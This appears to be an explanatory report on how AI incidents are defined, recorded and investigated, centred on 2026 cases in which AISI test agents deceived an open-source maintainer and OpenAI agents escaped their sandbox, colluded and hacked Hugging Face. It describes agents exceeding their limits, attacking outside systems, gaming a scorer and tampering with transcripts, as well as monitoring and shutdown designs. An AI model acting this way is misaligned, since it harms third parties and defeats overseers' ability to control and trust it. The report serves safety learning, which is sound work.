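# Using past AI incidents to revise safety plans, design tabletop exercises and update regulation

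## What counts as an AI incident, and who keeps the records?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays, or appears to play, a part in harm. In one small case, a social network's translation feature turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them", and the user was arrested. Incidents also include disasters such as the crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, where people disagree about how far technology or human error was to blame. McGregor (2021) cites both cases in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* and argues that companies repeat the same mistakes with AI because the field, unlike aviation, has no shared record of its failures.

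Learning from an incident starts when someone records it. Investigators then reconstruct its causes and propose changes, some of which the organisation makes. An exercise or the next real event shows whether those changes work. A weak record harms every later step, because investigators cannot explain an action that nobody logged, and without an explanation a developer can hardly fix the fault.

An AI developer may make the changes in its safety framework, a published plan that states which risks the company tests for and which safeguards it will apply at each level of risk. For example, a company might promise tighter security once a model can give real help with cyberattacks.

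In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a crisis discuss a fictional one and say what they would decide, without touching any live system. As the story unfolds, the organisers hand out new pieces of information, called "injects", each of which requires a decision. Afterwards, someone writes an after-action report on what went well and badly, with recommendations. Organisations also write these reports after real emergencies.

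### Three definitions

The AI Incident Database, the public collection that McGregor founded, at first defined incidents broadly, as situations in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm". Its current definition refers to an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The word "alleged" allows editors to include a case before a court or an investigator has established what the system did.

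The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an incident more narrowly. Under its 2024 definition, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; harm to property, communities or the environment; or violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, notes that the OECD classes events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as "hazards". The EU and California have written even narrower definitions into the laws that require companies to report incidents.

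In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) wrote voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. These agents are systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because an executive order had told agencies to do so.

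NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach explicit or implicit limits the operator has set on the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A National Law Review article points out that this excludes actions caused by prompt injection, such as when an attacker hides text in a web page to redirect an agent that reads it, because those actions count as instructed. The article also contrasts control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with the older legal idea of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target.

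The US definition does not require harm. An agent that makes a significant payment without authority has caused a control incident even if the bank reverses the payment within the hour. But the definition is narrower than the other two in one respect. It excludes a fraudster's harmful deepfake because a person directed it, and it may exclude a chatbot's dangerous advice because the chatbot may never have gone outside its task. Much of what the AI Incident Database collects would probably not meet the US definition.

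### The July 2026 tests

A case from the UK shows how far the definitions diverge. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that AISI ran 43 times, accounted for 17 of them. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

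Most of the trouble came from one agent, which tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the proposal. The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

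AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It words this finding slightly more cautiously in its technical report than in its public summary, adding "to the best of our knowledge" in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

Under the AI Incident Database's definition, the tests count as an incident because they came close to causing harm. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Under the OECD's definition, they count as a hazard rather than an incident, as long as the finding of no harm stands. A maintainer who has to fend off invented people has arguably already been harmed, but deception and lost time do not fit easily into any of the OECD's four categories of harm.

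The US definition came out after the tests and fits them best, although AISI's choices complicate the match. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people or to avoid deceiving them, so the agents broke no explicit rule. The match therefore depends on the word "implicit" in the definition, and it seems fair to say that a government test on simulated networks carries an implicit limit against attacking strangers. The prompts are a harder problem, because in a number of runs a configuration error led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could only solve the challenge by going beyond the intended scope. A strict reader might say the agent was partly instructed to do what it did in those runs, but AISI saw the same kind of conduct in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, which considerably weakens that reading.

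An agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Whether these later agents acted uninstructed depends on whether the definition allows another agent in the same evaluation to be an "adversarial source". The definition's phrase "one or more" agents suggests treating the group as a single culprit, but an investigator could argue either way.

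### What near misses add

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. Aviation has long recorded such events under slightly different names. McGregor explains that an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an aviation incident is a case in which the risk of an accident rises substantially. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns a crew member. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor attributes part of the improvement to recording and studying both kinds of event. The figure doesn't show how large that part is, because safety systems and pilot training also improved over the same decades.

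The July tests are a fairly concrete example of why near misses should be recorded. A maintainer's caution prevented a successful attack, but the agent would have acted the same way if the maintainer had clicked "approve". A record limited to actual harm would include the attack if it had succeeded but omit the near miss, although a developer could learn almost the same things about the agent from either.

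Near misses are harder to define than incidents that cause harm, because someone has to decide how close to harm an event must come to count. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. They also find that mature high-risk industries collect near misses as part of their monitoring, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

The US agencies have their own definition of a near miss. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition depends on how close the event came to breaching the operator's limits, not on how close it came to causing harm. For example, an agent that tries to reach a forbidden server but is blocked by the network may qualify. The July tests are a near miss in the ordinary sense but a full incident under the US definitions, so anyone adding up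 near misses from several sources needs to check which definition each source uses.

Counting incidents raises a similar problem. AISI treats the July events as one incident with 19 actions across 10 runs, and a database could reasonably record any of the three numbers. None of them is a failure rate for products on the market, as Eurasia Review rightly warns, because AISI had removed safeguards that ordinary users cannot remove.

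Official vocabulary may change again. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on incident management in May 2026, and their recommendations included using consistent terms to classify incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is now considering guidance in two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. An event like the July tests could fall under both.

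### The public collections

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to an account of an AI failure published in the popular, trade or academic press, and a leaderboard of contributors encourages people to send more. Editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. Incident 3, the Boeing crashes, had 18 reports when the database was new. The database opened with over 1,000 reports but fewer incidents, so anyone comparing the sizes of collections needs to know whether a headline total refers to reports or incidents.

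The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases from news media and applies the OECD's own definitions. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository accepts submissions from the public. Its definition includes events that only potentially cause harm, but the event must have become public. By that rule, the July tests, which AISI discovered on 28 July, could not have qualified as an incident until AISI published its account on 4 August.

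The MIT AI Incident Tracker mainly classifies incidents, using two schemes that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first built for AI risks in general. One scheme covers causes: which entity was responsible, whether it acted intentionally, and at what stage. The other divides harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database also hosts these schemes and others, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. A search by category can therefore miss relevant cases.

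Much of this comes from press reports, which are not a random sample of failures. McGregor acknowledged at the outset that the incidents with the most reports are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both. A chatbot that seems to have encouraged a suicide makes the news, but a hiring tool that marks thousands of applicants down by a few points may never do so, because no single applicant sees anything unusual. Detecting harms spread this thinly depends on the people affected noticing something and complaining to the company, the police or a reporter.

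This limits what anyone can conclude from the totals. McGregor hoped in 2021 that researchers would use the database to follow how the rate of incidents in areas such as policing changes over time. A rising count could mean more failures, but it could equally mean more reporters on the subject or more volunteers sending links. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms" and mentions that the *Guardian* relied on its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". "Standard measure" seems too strong, because the collections are poor evidence of how often a type of failure happens. They are good evidence that it has happened and can happen again, which is most of what a product manager or an exercise designer needs from them.

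### What developers' own records hold

Failures inside a laboratory enter the public record only when the laboratory discloses them. Four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He counts over 80 himself but does not explain how he reached that figure. The delays he lists are easier to assess. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Newspaper archives could not have included either case during those delays.

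Developers can hold far more records of an incident than outsiders see. The US guidance advises them to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the test environment, network logs, the sequence of an agent's reasoning and tool use, and any actions or tool calls that the system rejected. Rejected actions and calls are near misses almost by definition, and they leave no trace outside the company, so a database built on news reports cannot include them unless the company discloses them. Internal files can also show which permissions staff changed, which risks they had assumed would not arise, and who was supposed to raise the alarm.

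Companies have a reason to keep such material private, because a claimant's lawyers can demand a written account of harm in court. McGregor thinks this explains much of the companies' silence. Many firms instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve part of the same purpose without being labelled as records of harm. Developers can also exchange safety information with one another. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this continuing exchange from incident reporting, the formal notification of a government body. Neither process necessarily produces a public record.

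The developer's file is still incomplete. It shows what an agent sent, but the effect on the receiving system is recorded in the system owner's logs, which TechRadar notes companies typically keep for 90 days. An 84-day delay in notification leaves the victim less than a week to save the evidence. Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Investigators also can't count on reproducing the event, because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions.

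Some questions remain open even when investigators have the transcripts. AISI reviewed all 122 runs through automated scanning and expert reading, but still could not say when the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

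## How is an incident analysed so that it yields usable lessons?

Accident investigators generally begin with a timeline. They put logs, alerts, messages and people's recollections in order and note what each person knew at the time, because a decision that looks careless afterwards may have been sensible given that information. Next they list the barriers that should have stopped the event, such as a firewall, a permission or a supervisor, and establish whether each one failed, worked too late or never existed. They then look for what contributed to each failure. Knowing that a guard ignored an alarm, for example, is far more useful if they also know that the same alarm had gone off falsely forty times that week.

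The last step is to turn these findings into corrective actions, which are specific changes that each have an owner and a deadline. For example, the head of security might commit to ensuring by 1 December that every test shuts down when an agent contacts an outside address. An auditor could check whether this was done, but nobody could establish whether an action as vague as "improve monitoring" had been carried out.

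### Three kinds of cause

Aviation investigators use a standard scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, to look for causes beyond the pilot. It sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the quality of supervision, and the practices of the organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies a similar chain of causes to AI agents, divided into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

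System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and they stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). One system factor can cause many similar incidents. In May 2025, a change to its system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

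Contextual factors are specific to the task. The user's request may be ambiguous, a tool may be broken or give the agent more power than it needs, or a web page may contain hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident and occur when the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a bad decision or carries out an action wrongly.

Most incidents involve more than one category of factor. Suppose text on a web page hijacks an agent and makes it send a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to filter what it reads is a system factor. The distinction matters because different people can fix each one. The developer can improve the filtering, and the company using the agent can block malicious sites. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and advise analysts to choose whichever one best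 helps find a remedy.

Each category also needs its own evidence. Activity logs, which include the user's prompts and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), mainly help identify cognitive errors. Details of the agent's tools and their permissions are relevant to contextual factors. For system factors, an investigator needs the developer's documentation and preferably access to the system itself, because documents may not be enough. After OpenAI made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suggested that several changes to training, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. A file describing each change would not have revealed this, but an investigator with access to the system could test the combinations.

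A model's chain of thought is unusually valuable evidence, but a developer can make it unreliable through training. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. A company that trains its models to write reasoning that looks acceptable may therefore lose its best record of why an agent misbehaved.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

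In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, a technical report on the whole episode. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its researchers wrote with one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

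The agents were attempting ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can develop a working attack on flawed software. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, as AISI did in its own tests later that month. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

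Agents had been exchanging notes without permission since May, and OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put it. The two reports together give this timeline for July:

- 4–7 July: Heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal store of software packages. OpenAI found that the store had been compromised, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.
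- 8 July: Agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the rebuilt store. They also began using the store as a message board.
- 10 July: An agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them on the board.
- 11 July: Agents extracted data from a Hugging Face server early in the morning and were running their own commands there by the afternoon.
- 12 July: Within 13 hours of running those first commands, agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. Many agents then stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish.
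- 13 July: Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
- 19–21 July: An alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure led its staff to the truth. They recognised the connection on 20 July, informed Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly a day later.

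OpenAI therefore learned of the attack a week after it had ended, and found out because agents had moved on to its own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and each was supposed to work alone. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, in its own forensic analysis, counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

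The agents were more organised than these totals suggest. One handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others recruited agents that were near the end of their computing budgets and pressed them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the group could learn from the results. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Investigators would have missed much of this if they had analysed only one agent's log.

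### Causes in the two reports

Both reports identify impossible tasks as a factor. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is strong evidence that agents looked for ways to bypass the test when they could not solve the tasks. METR cites a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, who think 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. Both figures can be right if models sometimes got the correct answer without using that flaw.

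OpenAI also blames its training. Its staff used AI tools to review the chains of thought from past training runs. They found that cheating, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during runs that contributed to the research model. In one example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Persistence made the problem worse, since agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board.

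The reports differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI thinks they tried to cheat by finding solutions, which matches the account Fortune (2026) gave in July. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer (the program that marks each attempt) worked. METR's AI tools examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. METR's reading still seems better supported, because the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours of setting up the board.

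The agents held those answers back because they mistakenly believed the scorer would inspect their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained an answer improperly. They had reached this conclusion after reading the benchmark's published paper, but OpenAI was not running any such check. METR's understanding is that the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face largely to get around a check that did not exist.

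Ezell and colleagues' categories fit the case well. The training is a system factor, the impossible tasks and the shared package store are contextual factors, and the false conclusion about the scorer is a cognitive error. The decision to attack an outside company was a different kind of error. Agents often wrote in their chains of thought that Hugging Face was outside their task, but over 90% of those that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in anyway. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused. Clearer instructions alone would probably not have prevented the attack, because most of the agents already had the relevant information.

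### The causes as a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram with the harmful event at the top and the conditions that produced it underneath. Some conditions matter only in combination, and engineers join these with an "AND" gate. Where any one condition is enough, they use an "OR" gate. A simplified tree for the Hugging Face attack might look like this:

- Agents break into Hugging Face (AND)
  - Agents look for a way around the test (OR)
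    - The task is impossible to solve as intended
    - Training has rewarded shortcuts
  - Agents reach the internet (AND)
    - The package store has a flaw that agents can find
    - No separate control blocks traffic leaving through the store
  - Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (AND)
    - Working credentials are available online
    - Hugging Face's software has flaws
  - OpenAI does not stop the agents in time (AND)
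    - No monitor checks the agents' reasoning during these tests
    - No other alert leads staff to end the tests

Removing any one condition under an AND gate breaks that branch, and breaking one main branch prevents the event at the top. To break a branch under an OR gate, an organisation has to remove every condition. Replacing the impossible tasks, for example, would not be enough if training had already taught the model to look for shortcuts.

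The tree also shows why OpenAI's repair of 5–6 July failed. Engineers fixed the flaw they knew about, but the agents found another. "A flaw that agents can find" is really an OR gate with an unknown number of inputs, so any one remaining flaw was enough. A separate control on outgoing traffic would have blocked this branch whichever flaw the agents used.

Engineers can put probabilities on a tree. If the conditions under an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply, so four conditions that each hold one time in ten will all hold one time in 10,000. But if 20,000 agents each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did launch agents by the tens of thousands.

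Even this calculation is too optimistic, because the agents were not independent. Once one of them had found the credentials and posted them, hundreds of others could use them. Fault trees were also designed for parts that fail by chance, such as valves and relays, but these agents were actively looking for weaknesses. In a case like this, a fault tree is useful for finding missing barriers, but the probability it gives for the whole incident is not very reliable.

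### From causes to corrective actions

OpenAI published a plan of action with its report. The table matches the main causes to the changes it has made or promised.

| Cause | Named by | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents could not solve as intended | OpenAI and METR | Blocked ExploitGym on 20 July; the plan has no step for finding impossible tasks in other tests |
| Training that rewarded cheating and probing | OpenAI | Discourage this behaviour throughout training and set thresholds for intervening in a training run |
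| A shared store that let isolated agents communicate | OpenAI and METR | Removed the store from the test environment; more training on how to treat messages from unverified sources |
| A route to the internet through the store | OpenAI and METR | Two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work |
| Monitoring of reasoning that focused on coding agents and neglected research | OpenAI | Extend monitoring to all work in which a model has tools, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes |
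| Unclear responsibility for misbehaviour that was neither an ordinary safety problem nor an ordinary security one | OpenAI | Define levels of severity, the teams that must respond and who may stop a test |

The plan is weakest on the first row, impossible tasks. Both reports name this cause, and it has the clearest numbers behind it, but the plan addresses it only indirectly, by trying to make models behave better when they meet an impossible task. OpenAI says that it tries to fix faulty tasks in training and that the scale of its training makes it hard to catch them all. That is a fair reason not to promise to eliminate them, but a weaker reason to set no target.

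Few of the promises are corrective actions in the strict sense. The published plan gives no completion dates and names nobody responsible for any particular change. Its "Changes made" section includes tools that OpenAI "is developing". OpenAI may well have set owners and deadlines internally, but outsiders can't check them. The 30-minute target for notifying staff is more useful because an auditor could compare it with records of real alerts.

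### How far to trust the inquiry

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. The three researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They agreed on seven questions with the company, which could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

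The study covered one week in practice. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary for Redwood Research (2026) both give the dates as 7–13 July. METR gives the official start as 26 June, but almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The study's terms excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, how the behaviour had developed in training, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs.

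These exclusions cover much of the table above. Outsiders examined what the agents did during the attack and why, but not whether OpenAI had correctly identified the faults in its training or whether its remedies would work, so readers have only OpenAI's word on those two points. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three investigators, told The Indian Express that the inquiry had arguably missed the most important parts. He said the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was.

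Time also limited the analysis. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. The extra visits mattered because the number of available transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. Only on the last visit did the researchers learn that a term they had taken for a phase of a collective project was the name of an agent, one of the main coordinators, so a report based only on the first two days would have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

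Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the dominant problem was that the AI analysis "was very credulous". For example, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change, although those agents were part of the same attack.

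METR expects that some errors remain and cannot rule out that its AI analysts deliberately misled it, though it saw no specific case of this. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable because a simple text search for use of the main message board found almost the same number of transcripts. The breakdown of motives is much less reliable because it depends on an AI system's judgement of another AI system's reasoning.

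The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found altered records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, although every case it found was a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but an investigator with a wider remit would want to resolve the discrepancy. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but it suggests OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on that reasoning may have helped. If so, the case supports Ezell and colleagues' concern about preserving chains of thought.

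OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. A spokesperson told The Indian Express that the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and that OpenAI would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. METR also praised the company's openness, and few developers have shown outsiders this much. But METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it made some drafting and editing choices partly to avoid discouraging future invitations. It stands by its conclusions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that outside experts already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

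### Comparing many incidents

Investigating a single incident can explain it in depth but can't show which features recur across incidents. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked for patterns in all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. They sorted the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. They then studied the 48 in which a developer or user of the system had publicly acknowledged the event, and finally compared similar incidents that had and had not drawn a response.

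One study of AI incidents found that having an identifiable culprit did not make accountability more likely. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and operated the system. Deepfake cases, where often nobody knew who was responsible, created the greatest demand for action and new laws. The study also found tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post.

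These findings show how institutions behave after a failure but reveal little about why systems fail. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that press reports usually lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid repeating a mistake. They contrast the database with Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk from that one event because public investigators had already published detailed reports on it. One well-documented crash may be more useful to an engineer than hundreds of news stories, but a regulator trying to find out where companies tend to stay silent would learn more from the database. The database's bias towards newsworthy failures limits its usefulness to both.

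Comparing cases is more useful to engineers when each has been investigated well. The OpenAI incident and AISI's tests took place within three weeks of each other, with mostly different models. In both, some agents faced tasks that were impossible, or appeared so, within the permitted limits, and agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another in places not meant for that. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they suggest that removing OpenAI's package store will not solve the problem by itself, because AISI's agents left messages on GitHub.

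## How have AI developers revised their safety plans after incidents, and did it help?

In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, overly flattering, and withdrew it within days. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, traces the flattery to training on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that praise them, so training on those ratings teaches the model to praise them.

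OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that some expert testers had found a model's behaviour slightly off before its release. The company released the model anyway because its automated tests and trials with users looked good, although none of those tests measured flattery. It then changed its launch reviews so that bad behaviour could block a release even when the scores were good.

A launch review only helps with models that a company is about to launch. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the new review did not apply to them.

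### The written framework

OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, as Maundrill notes in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026), and revised it in April 2025. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

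The July attack exposed a possible gap between these two rules. A dangerous model could fall outside both if it is not rated Critical and is never released. OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating for cyber capability in August, and it did so for an upcoming model called Astra, not the research model behind the attack.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards in training and deployment. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, a stronger word than OpenAI used. No new edition seems to have appeared by early December, although OpenAI had described the 2025 version as a living document in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance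 Framework in May 2026, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law. It is based on the Preparedness Framework and also predates the Hugging Face breach.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to change its operations first, because engineers can close a network route long before executives agree on a policy. But the company can reverse an operational change without telling anyone. Outsiders can compare a published framework with the company's conduct, and employees can cite it when a deadline is close.

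### Isolation, monitoring and shutdown

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

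OpenAI reduced standing permissions in its research systems and removed the package store through which the agents had escaped. It designed its new network controls so that an agent that took over one component still could not reach the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) went further and said that frontier models should train with no live internet access. Teams of the company's strongest models now continually try to break out, so that engineers can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

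Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the models its staff used for everyday work and those in its most advanced training runs, not the cyber evaluation in which the attack began. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reports. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has a stricter rule for Astra, requiring monitoring whenever that model uses tools.

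OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a monitoring system with four layers, which use little computing at first and more later:

- Probes look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little.
- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment.
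- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Comparing transcripts with network logs is a useful safeguard because an agent that tampered with its own transcript, as some did in July, would also have to alter a separate log to hide what it did.

OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts starts when the system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection even if everyone met the targets. OpenAI later built a tool that makes pausing the work much faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the tool connects to every job that runs a model in the company's research systems and stops the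 model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails.

Monitoring and investigating models takes computing power, money and staff time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so a test that used 1,000 hours of chip time would need about 200 more. This estimate covers only monitored work and varies widely between tasks, though Constantin describes it as a fifth of the machine. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing for the investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to move engineers to security work.

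### Safety cases and reviews between stages

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They require the people who want to proceed to show that the system is safe enough, whereas a clean test result may only mean that the tests missed a problem.

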